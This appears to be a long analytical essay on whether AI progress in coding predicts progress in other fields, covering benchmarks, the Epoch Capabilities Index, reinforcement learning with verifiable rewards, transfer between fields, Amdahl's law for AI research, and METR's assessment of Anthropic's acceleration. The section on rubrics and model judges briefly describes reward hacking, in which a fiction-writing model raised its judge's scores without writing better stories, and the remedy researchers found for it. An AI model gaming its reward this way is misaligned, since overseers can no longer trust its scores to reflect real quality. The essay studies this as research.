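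*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) compares AI with people directly. It gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

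The odds of success on this freelance-work benchmark rose about 27-fold in a little over a year. If the odds fell with task length as steeply as they do on METR's tasks, the horizon would have doubled about five and a half times, or once every 2.3 months, compared with every 3.6 months for coding. This estimate is uncertain because the real slope is unknown, a score as low as 2.5% is an unreliable starting point, and one model accounts for half of the final score. But a forecaster who assumed that AI progress outside coding must be slow would have been badly wrong about this benchmark.

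AI still seems to be worse at freelance work than at coding, even though it is improving at least as fast there. A model with GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour software horizon would be expected to score 21% on METR-style tasks of about 180 hours, and most freelance projects are probably much shorter than that.

### Forecasting, perception and robots

Some abilities have no natural task length. An election isn't harder to predict because a forecaster spends longer on it, so researchers compare AI's accuracy at forecasting with people's. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small that spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

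Frontier models are poor at predicting when scientific advances will happen. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions built from 4,760 scientific advances. When asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, no model was right more than 52.6% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. GPT-5.4 chose the method that would work from four options 79% of the time, but the dates it predicted for the advances were more than nine months too late on average.

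The models were older than those in the Metaculus contest, which may explain part of the difference. They did little better on advances from before their training data ended, which could have appeared in that data. This suggests that the questions were hard for reasons besides predicting the future, such as small changes of detail that made a true statement false. Still, "forecasting" is evidently too broad a class to be described by a single trend.

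On visual perception, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they also had to be right on repeated tries and close variants. Perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This fits older OSWorld results, where more than three quarters of the failures its researchers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. *Humanity's First Exam* can't show how fast perception is improving, since it reports a single set of results on questions chosen partly because models had failed them.

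The evidence on robots is thinner still. Anthropic says its newest models made substantial progress on robotics evaluations but gives no growth rate. Kwa, writing for METR (2026), puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Software horizons were around two hours when Sonnet 4.5 came out, roughly 60 times as long. If the robotics horizon doubles every four months, it would reach two hours in two years. If it improves as slowly as Tesla's driving software, it would take about ten. A second measurement of the same robot tasks would help a forecaster more than a more precise version of the first.

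### Is there one underlying trend?

The best argument for using coding as a guide to other fields is that models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. R&D World's table gives scores for four models, released at around the same time, on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert academic questions answered without tools. The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, and the correlation between the scores is above 0.99. Their order is also nearly the same on web research and computer use. Four models is a very small sample, and three of them come from Anthropic, but a forecaster who knew only the coding scores would have guessed the other scores well.

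The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this pattern into a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model *m* an ability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and predicts the score as:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)))

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores, with a penalty for extreme values. This allows comparisons between two models that have no benchmarks in common, as long as enough other models' scores link those benchmarks. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, because adding ten points to every ability and difficulty wouldn't change the predictions.

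Liu and colleagues note that abilities estimated this way correlate with METR's time horizons. If one number per model can predict scores in programming, mathematics and science, whatever raises that number probably helps in all of them. This was not true of earlier AI. Ho describes a calculation by his colleague Tamay Besiroglu that would give chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings is speculative, but the programs were strong at chess and couldn't do anything else.

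But a common factor doesn't imply a common rate. If coding ability doubles every four months and driving ability every 20, both rise in straight lines on a log scale and correlate perfectly over time. One factor can describe both, with a steep slope for coding and a shallow one for driving. Any two things that improve over the same years will also correlate, whether or not they share a cause, so comparing models released at the same time is more informative than comparing long trends.

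The factor also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Suppose eight of ten benchmarks measure only mathematical and coding skill, the other two measure only perception, and the two skills are unrelated. A single factor would still explain 80% of the variation, because eight of the ten tests measure the same thing, and someone could easily mistake that factor for general ability. The ECI may have this problem to some extent, because real benchmarks lean heavily toward work that a computer can present and grade. Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI ranked them the other way round. Liu and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the choice of benchmarks.

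Tasks that no model can do are missing for a more technical reason. If every model scores zero on a task, the data can't show whether it is slightly or vastly too hard. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their cybersecurity data because the difficulty estimates would be unreliable. This is sensible for measuring models, but it means the common scale covers only work that AI has already begun to do.

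A single ability score predicts success better on some benchmarks than on others. In Liu and colleagues' results, success fell sharply as tasks got harder on METR's tasks and SWE-bench, but much more gradually on GDPval. Overall ability is therefore a weaker predictor of whether a model will complete a given GDPval task, although inconsistent grading by the AI judge could also produce this gradual decline. Models with similar overall ability can also have different strengths. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 at visual precision and worse at asking the user questions at the right time.

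A fairer test would predict scores in fields left out of the ability estimates. Epoch AI could estimate abilities from coding, mathematics and science alone, record predictions of the next models' scores in nursing or accountancy, and then compare them with the results. If the predictions were accurate for several fields unlike coding, forecasters would have good reason to extend the common trend to fields that nobody has measured yet. High correlations among existing benchmarks mainly justify extending it to fields similar to those the benchmarks cover.

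## Which properties of coding make it a fair guide to another field?

Nobody has measured the trend in AI progress for most occupations, so a forecaster often has to ask whether the causes of progress in coding also apply to the target field. Eight properties of coding are plausible causes: automatic checking, fast and cheap feedback, plentiful recorded data, fully digital work, environments that developers can reset, little need for unwritten context, tolerance of failed attempts, and heavy investment by AI companies that use the product themselves. Several matter because of how developers now train models.

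### Learning from answers a program can check

Developers first train a model to predict text in an enormous number of documents, then improve it with reinforcement learning. When a program can check the answers, they call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says RLVR became a standard stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

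Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, set out a common version. The model makes several attempts at the same task, say eight. A program gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − average *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets a score of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The software adjusts the model to make the word choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, and limits how much the model can change in one step. It repeats this over thousands of tasks.

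Nobody has to show the model how to solve anything, so developers need only tasks, checkers and computing power. But if all eight attempts at a task pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can already solve some of the time. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) threw out training tasks that a weak model solved in at least 15 of 16 tries and those that a strong model never solved.

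Coding and mathematics suit this method because answers are easy to check. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, or compare the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that tests can come with the task itself, so a model can also use them while it works on a new problem, whereas an answer key exists only for problems that somebody has already solved.

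### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

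Wei's law is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He bases verifiability on five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. He predicts that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five. People can make a task more verifiable in advance, for example by writing thorough tests before writing the program.

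Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, makes a similar argument by comparing AI with older computers. In the 1980s, the best sign that a computer would take over a job was that someone could write the work down as exact rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. He thinks the best sign now is that a model can practise the job. For that, the model needs an environment that it can reset, that allows many attempts and that rewards each one automatically. For other jobs, developers have to hope that skills generalise, or fall back on imitation.

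Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. This supports the law less than it seems to, because there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, and AI might have improved just as much on those. Testing the law requires comparing fields that have some of coding's properties but lack others.

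### The eight properties

Of these properties, the training method depends most directly on automatic checking, since without it there is no reward. Even in coding, automatic checking is incomplete. Keles, a programmer who writes about verification, argues that tests cover only the facts their author chose to state, and that two people would rarely write the same tests for one system. This helps explain why project maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. AI can also improve quickly at work that can't be checked automatically, as it has on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which people have to judge.

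A model can practise more when feedback is fast and cheap. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports putting a small model through about 61,000 attempts at maths problems in roughly three hours, on one machine with eight graphics processors. If each attempt were a laboratory experiment that took a day, a laboratory running 100 at once would need about 20 months. Forecasting world events is a counterexample, because AI systems nearly caught up with professional forecasters on Metaculus within a year even though the answers arrive weeks or months later. Developers can get around the delay by using past questions with known answers, which is harder with experiments that nobody has run.

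Plentiful recorded data gives a model enough skill to succeed at some of its first attempts. Cheng and colleagues trained models on 3,000 examples from each of six fields in turn. The models improved at maths, code and science even when the examples came from another field, but to improve at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output or answering questions about tables, they needed examples of that task. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because the models had already read a lot of maths, code and science. Difficulty may also be part of the reason, because training on other fields raised scores less on hard maths and coding tests than on easy ones.

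When a field lacks training data, developers can sometimes generate it. Zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, are probably rare in training text. Cheng and colleagues generated thousands of them by computer. After training on the full collection of tasks, their smaller model scored 39% on new puzzles, while three similar models trained mainly on maths and science scored 1% or less.

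When work is wholly digital, a developer can run thousands of copies of a task at once, whereas a thousand robots need space, power and repairs. Wei thinks progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there. But being digital doesn't by itself make a field comparable to coding. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists counting the objects in an image, which is also a wholly digital task, among the simple tasks that leading systems still struggled with.

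The training method compares attempts that begin from the same point, so it works best when developers can reset the environment. They can quickly restore a folder of code to its earlier state, but a barrister cannot repeatedly argue the same case before the same jury. Resetting helps little, however, if the model almost never succeeds. The ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from coloured grids, are digital, checkable and resettable, but Cheng and colleagues' larger model solved fewer than 8% of them after training on puzzles of this kind.

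Unwritten context is the unrecorded knowledge an experienced worker has of a client, a codebase or an office. It is missing from the training data and the instructions, and a checker can't test for it. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale argues in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* that coding tasks need less of it than most valuable work, and so doubts that the coding trend carries over to other work. METR's outside contractors and its regular maintainers differed in speed by a factor of 5 to 18, which gives a sense of the size of the effect. That factor equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months at the recent pace.

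That would be a level gap, and it need not stop progress. For example, AI slowed the experienced developers in METR's early 2025 trial but probably sped up those who returned for the second trial. Companies can also write more down. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with the head of Anthropic, Patel remarks that an AI can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes.

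Tolerance of failed attempts helps both in training, where a model learns from failures what to avoid, and in use. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 independent tries. If a test can pick out the success, the other 31 attempts use up only computing time. Google's AlphaEvolve works roughly like this, generating and testing huge numbers of candidate solutions to a single problem. Surgeons can't retry an operation this way. Even in fields where failure does harm in practice, though, AI can sometimes train where it doesn't. A hacker who fails may alert the defenders of a real network, but the AI Security Institute's simulated networks have no defenders, and AI's cybersecurity skills have improved about as fast as its coding.

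Investment determines which of the suitable fields developers train on. Karpathy (2026) said in a talk, summarised in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, that AI companies build more training environments for work that is worth more money, such as code, and that many other checkable tasks probably never made it into training. His example was a leading model that may advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, leaving the car behind. AI companies also employ thousands of programmers, who notice faults in a coding tool on the day they appear. However, investment doesn't guarantee fast progress. Carmakers have spent heavily on self-driving for over a decade and collected data from their own customers, but Tesla's software has improved far more slowly than AI coding.

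The properties should affect a forecast in different ways. Recorded data and written context mainly influence how well a model does before anyone trains it for a field, so a shortage of either suggests a level gap. A rate gap is more likely where a field lacks checking, feedback, resets or mistakes that do little harm, because these influence how quickly the model improves with practice. Investment can change both gaps, and the amount invested can itself change within a year if a company decides that a field such as accountancy is worth the money.

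### Does practice on checkable tasks help with the rest?

Uncheckable fields may still keep up with coding if skills carry over between fields, for example if a model that practises maths also gets better at giving advice. Dario Amodei made this argument in reply to Patel in early 2026, saying that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to others. He was 90% confident that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His only fundamental doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

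Amodei reasons from the history of text prediction. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other writing. Models began to generalise when developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to produce the same generalisation as it spreads from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks. Patel objected that if models generalised well, companies would hardly need to build special environments to teach them each office program. Amodei replied that developers build the environments for variety and aren't trying to cover every skill. A commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, takes the middle position that models often do well on tasks they weren't trained on, but less well than on tasks they were.

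Published experiments support that middle position. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that had become good at maths and found that most had not improved elsewhere. They then trained one model on maths in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitating a stronger model's written solutions. Both versions got much better at maths. On a coding benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%. On four tests of conversation, common sense and following instructions, the average rose from 46% to 53% with reinforcement learning and fell to 21% with imitation.

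Some of the improvement may come only from learning to give answers in the expected form. The original model scored 11% on a planning test, and every version that Huan and colleagues trained scored between 65% and 69%, whichever method they used. A jump that large and uniform suggests that the original model often failed to put its answer in the right form.

Yin and colleagues separated the effect of the training questions from that of the reward. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 questions each, either competition maths or ordinary chat requests. A program checked the maths answers. For chat they used a reward model, a second AI trained on human preferences to score responses. They also tried the reward model on maths.

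| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, automatic checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checkable maths produced 45% of the gain that chat training produced on one chat benchmark and 71% on the other. Using 46 times as many checkable questions didn't close the gap, as chat scores stayed about the same. Yin and colleagues also found that transfer from chat to maths was more complete. The chat-trained model was nearly as good at maths as the maths-trained one, even though it was trained without an answer key. An AI judged the chat benchmarks and may favour some of the same qualities as the reward model, so chat training's lead may be somewhat smaller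 than it looks.

Studies of different fields reach different conclusions about how well training on maths transfers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared guaranteed minimum accuracy in maths, code, database queries and general questions. Training on maths raised it in all the other fields, by as much as 25.9 points on general questions, while training on database queries lowered it in maths by 4 points. Yang and colleagues found maths to be among the least useful of six training fields. It improved their models' predictions of program output by 5.0 points, compared with 14.6 points for training on tables. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) attributes such differences to the reasoning strategies that training reinforces.

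Most of this research uses maths as the source field, which is the more serious gap for a forecaster who starts from coding. The little research on code has mixed results. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that training on code alone made a model 3.31% worse at maths, and that adding code to other training sometimes lowered performance.

Training on harder problems can also transfer less to other fields. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixture of maths problems with mostly difficult ones, the score on a hard maths contest rose by 5.9 points, but the score on an easy coding test fell by 9.2. If the same happens in large models, each gain in coding may bring less improvement elsewhere as AI companies move on to ever harder programming tasks.

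Amodei's argument is about breadth, though, and the experiments with several fields support it more. Cheng and colleagues found that training on a mixture of six fields worked about as well as, or better than, training on each field alone. Yang and colleagues found that a random mixture beat every single-field training set in all six fields. But the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and all six fields had checkable answers. Only the AI companies know how much broad training at full scale improves work that can't be checked.

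### Rubrics and model judges

Developers can also extend reinforcement learning directly to uncheckable work by having an AI mark it. They often give the AI a rubric, a list of criteria like those a teacher uses for essays. AI marking relies on the asymmetry Wei described, since a model may recognise the better of two stories without being able to write either.

The usual problem is reward hacking, in which the model learns to raise the judge's scores without doing better work. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found this when they trained a small model to write short fiction using a fixed rubric. The judge's scores kept rising, but within a few hundred training steps the stories had stopped improving in independent comparisons.

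Their remedy has two parts. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares the stories in pairs, and each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, the researchers also add a criterion to the rubric and give it half the total weight, so the model can't settle into exploiting the old criteria. With these changes, training kept improving the stories for more than 1,000 steps. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The same method raised scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of conversations about health, by 14.6%.

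The earlier *Writing-Zero* (2025) also found that a judge that compares pieces of writing in pairs can support stable training. So reinforcement learning can work in a field without automatic checks, and forecasters who treat "verifiable" as a yes-or-no property will be too pessimistic about fields like copywriting. However, beating an untrained small model is a modest result. Judges also help only where quality can be assessed from the text itself. No judge can tell from a treatment plan whether the patient will recover, or from a merger proposal whether the companies will work well together.

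### Moravec's paradox and Erdil's method

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, observed in the 1980s that computers could more easily match adults at chess or intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual explanation is that animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has given people extremely efficient ways of doing both. Algebra is far too recent for natural selection to have done the same, so people are bad at it and machines can match them more easily.

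Instead of extrapolating, Erdil expects AI to reach human level first where it has the largest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in algorithms. He takes a task's need for scientific skills as a sign that language models will automate it more easily, because evolution never optimised people for scientific reasoning. Some economists have treated the same need as a sign that a task will resist automation. METR's 2025 results fit Erdil's view, since models did about as well on science questions as on software and far worse at operating a desktop with a mouse.

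For tasks that AI can't yet do at all, Erdil uses the human brain to show what would be sufficient. A machine should be able to match a person if it has the brain's computing power (he estimates 10¹⁵ operations a second), about 10²⁴ operations of training, as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime, and a learning algorithm as good as the one evolution produced. By 2025, developers had everything but the algorithm for most tasks. He puts the computing needed to find it between what developers had already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and a ceiling of 10⁴⁵. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely and the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for mistakes in the model, then notes that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more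 computing power.

A range of fifteen powers of ten is too wide to help much with dates, so the method is more useful for predicting which fields AI will master first. Even for that, a list of properties can go out of date. Frey and Osborne's 2013 criteria included clear, measurable standards of success as well as rules that a programmer could write. Those standards sound much like Wei's law, and Erdil points out that they still matter, but now because they make reinforcement learning easier. A new training method could make today's list incomplete too.

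### Seven fields compared

The next table rates seven fields on the eight properties. "High" means about as favourable to AI progress as coding. The ratings are rough judgements about typical work in each field, and many jobs within a field would score differently.

| Field | Automatic checks | Fast, cheap feedback | Recorded data | Digital | Resettable | Little unwritten context | Tolerates failure | Investment |
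|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | High | High | High | High | High | High | High | High |
| Cybersecurity | High | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law | Low | Low | High | High | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Clinical medicine | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Laboratory science | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
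| Management | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Robotics | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |

These ratings lead to the following predictions, with the nearest evidence beside them.

| Field | Predicted level | Predicted rate | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Close to coding | Same as coding | Similar horizons to software in 2025, growing about as fast |
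| Cybersecurity | Slightly lower | Same as coding | Recent doubling times of about five months; level uncertain |
| Law | Lower | Slower | Large gains for students on set exercises; no trend for unaided work |
| Clinical medicine | Much lower | Slower | Better answers to health questions; no trend for treating patients |
| Laboratory science | Close to coding on written questions, much lower in experiments | Slower where experiments are needed | Science-question horizons similar to software; no trend for experiments |
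| Management | Much lower | Slower | Modest time savings that grow with each year's models; no trend for unaided work |
| Robotics | Much lower | Slower | A horizon about 60 times shorter than software for making coffee; growth rate unknown |

The predictions hold up well for mathematics and cybersecurity, but those fields are the most like coding, so they are a weak test of the list. For most of the other fields, researchers have measured only performance on exercises or how fast people work with AI. The law students made gains despite the low rating for law, but their exercises came with the relevant facts written down, which removed the main reason for expecting AI to do badly.

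Two kinds of work outside the table are harder to explain. One is computer use, which would rate highly on nearly every property because it is digital, a program can check the result, and a developer can reset a virtual desktop as easily as a folder of code. The ratings therefore predict a horizon close to coding's, but the actual horizon is 40 to 60 times shorter. Moravec's paradox suggests that the list should also include how much a task depends on seeing where things are and reacting when they move, as using a desktop does.

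Freelance work contradicts the ratings in the other direction. AI should have improved at it more slowly than at coding, because clients have unwritten tastes and people must judge the results. AI started from a lower level but then improved at least as fast. Skills learned on checkable tasks could have transferred, and training with model judges could also have contributed. For work done on a computer, poor ratings therefore seem to be a better reason to expect progress to start late than to expect it to be slow, although most of the evidence comes from one benchmark. Driving is the only field of physical work with a measured trend, and progress there has been slow.

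## Does AI that codes well automate AI research?

AI progress in coding could lead to progress in driving, medicine and other slow fields even if they have almost nothing in common with coding. AI researchers write a lot of code. If AI writes it for them, they may build better models sooner, and those models could do better at driving and medicine too. A forecaster who argues this way has to show that AI that codes well speeds up AI R&D, and that faster AI R&D helps fields that lack coding's advantages, but she doesn't have to extend the coding trend to any other field.

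*AI 2027* relies on a version of this argument, which a commenter on the newsletter Interconnects sets out in steps. AI first automates research engineering completely, a stage the scenario calls the "superhuman coder". From there, people would need perhaps five years to build an AI that can do all of AI research if they worked without AI, but less with superhuman coders to help. So even this very fast scenario treats coding and research as separate stages. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar distinction. It predicts that AI will do enormous software tasks if they are easy to check and need few new ideas, but is much less confident that AI will soon automate all of AI R&D.

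### Five parts of AI research

AI R&D includes writing code, running experiments, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next and obtaining computing power.

Coding is the part of AI research that AI has automated most. Tom's Hardware reports, citing Anthropic's own figures, that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Timing the code is enough to score this test, so it suits current training methods well.

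Running an experiment involves some programming and a lot of watching for faults, which OpenAI's agents already do fairly well. But a training run that takes three weeks on a given set of chips still takes three weeks when an agent watches it. A researcher then has to decide whether a small gain is luck and whether it will survive in a much larger model. Choosing research directions takes judgement, because it may be months before anyone knows whether the choice was good. The supply of computing power depends on money, chip factories and electricity, and hardly at all on who writes the code.

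### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes *S* times faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a researcher spends half her time coding and AI makes that half eight times faster, her overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8. If coding took no time at all, she would be only twice as fast.

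The same sum works with several parts. The next table divides 100 hours of a researcher's work in a made-up but plausible way.

| Work | Hours before AI | Speedup | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 50 | 8 times | 6.25 |
| Running experiments | 20 | 4 times | 5 |
| Interpreting results | 15 | 2 times | 7.5 |
| Choosing directions | 15 | None | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 3 times | 33.75 |

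She now works three times as fast, and choosing directions takes 44% of her time instead of 15%. Faster coding would save her at most another six hours. Computing power is not in the table because it is a resource, not a task that takes her time, so its effect needs a different calculation.

The table also shows that AI can considerably speed up research long before automating it. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing this possibility, since the report's argument dealt with full automation.

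### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa tried to work out what the figure implies for research, in an analysis that some of his METR colleagues disagree with. Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing each kind of work in the same proportions. If that were true and they had spent half their time coding, their code output could at most double, because even if coding took no time, they would have only twice as much time for everything else. So an eightfold increase means they now write much more code for each idea or experiment.

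How much that helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra code can replace other work. Amdahl's law is the case where σ = 0. At σ = 1, and with half the time spent on coding, research output is the square root of code times the square root of everything else, so eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. Kwa found that this multiplier stays between 2.75 and 2.91 as σ goes from 0.5 to 2.

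This is because researchers choose how to spend their time. If other work is the bottleneck (σ = 0.5), they should have moved most of their coding hours to that work, so they must be coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code in the hours left. If code is a good substitute for other work (σ = 2), they should be coding most of the day, and a speedup of less than five would explain the extra code. Both cases lead to nearly the same total.

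Kwa's estimate falls if the new lines are worth less than the old ones. It drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up important code less than routine code. It drops to about 2 if AI also uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, which is a rough central estimate from METR's early-2025 trial. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun, which would lower the estimate further. But Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code, which is surely too pessimistic. He settled on about 2.5.

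That figure describes how much faster the researchers work, but they also need computing power for their experiments. Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.5 times as productive would make research about 1.7 times as fast. The amount of code could therefore increase eightfold while research less than doubles in speed.

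### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the actual pace is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that it neither asked for nor received access to try them.

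METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything that was not public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed where redactions mattered to its conclusions. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so someone who saw all of it might still be unsure.

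Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's.

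The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on that version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the scale understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make 1.9 too high, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low for Anthropic.

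It is also unclear whether progress sped up or just jumped once, when Anthropic built the much larger Mythos models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump would explain the scores of the public models but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well, which would still be a lasting acceleration, but a smaller one.

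The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would inflate any comparison with it. Depending on how models are counted, more frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked for this in its study of public models by preparing the data in four ways, and its main conclusions held. The acceleration itself is fairly well supported, but a forecaster should not rely much on the difference between 1.4 and 1.9.

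### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase, though it says this estimate is substantially uncertain and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase, not of all Anthropic's progress, so if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

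Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the research speedup came from AI. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

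In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason, since its developers had earlier misjudged their own speed. Self-reports had already caused a dispute in the spring, when employees put their uplift from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one plausible meaning of that figure, which is that AI tools help Anthropic as much as if its staff could do everything four times as fast without them, including meetings and thinking. It calls this very unlikely.

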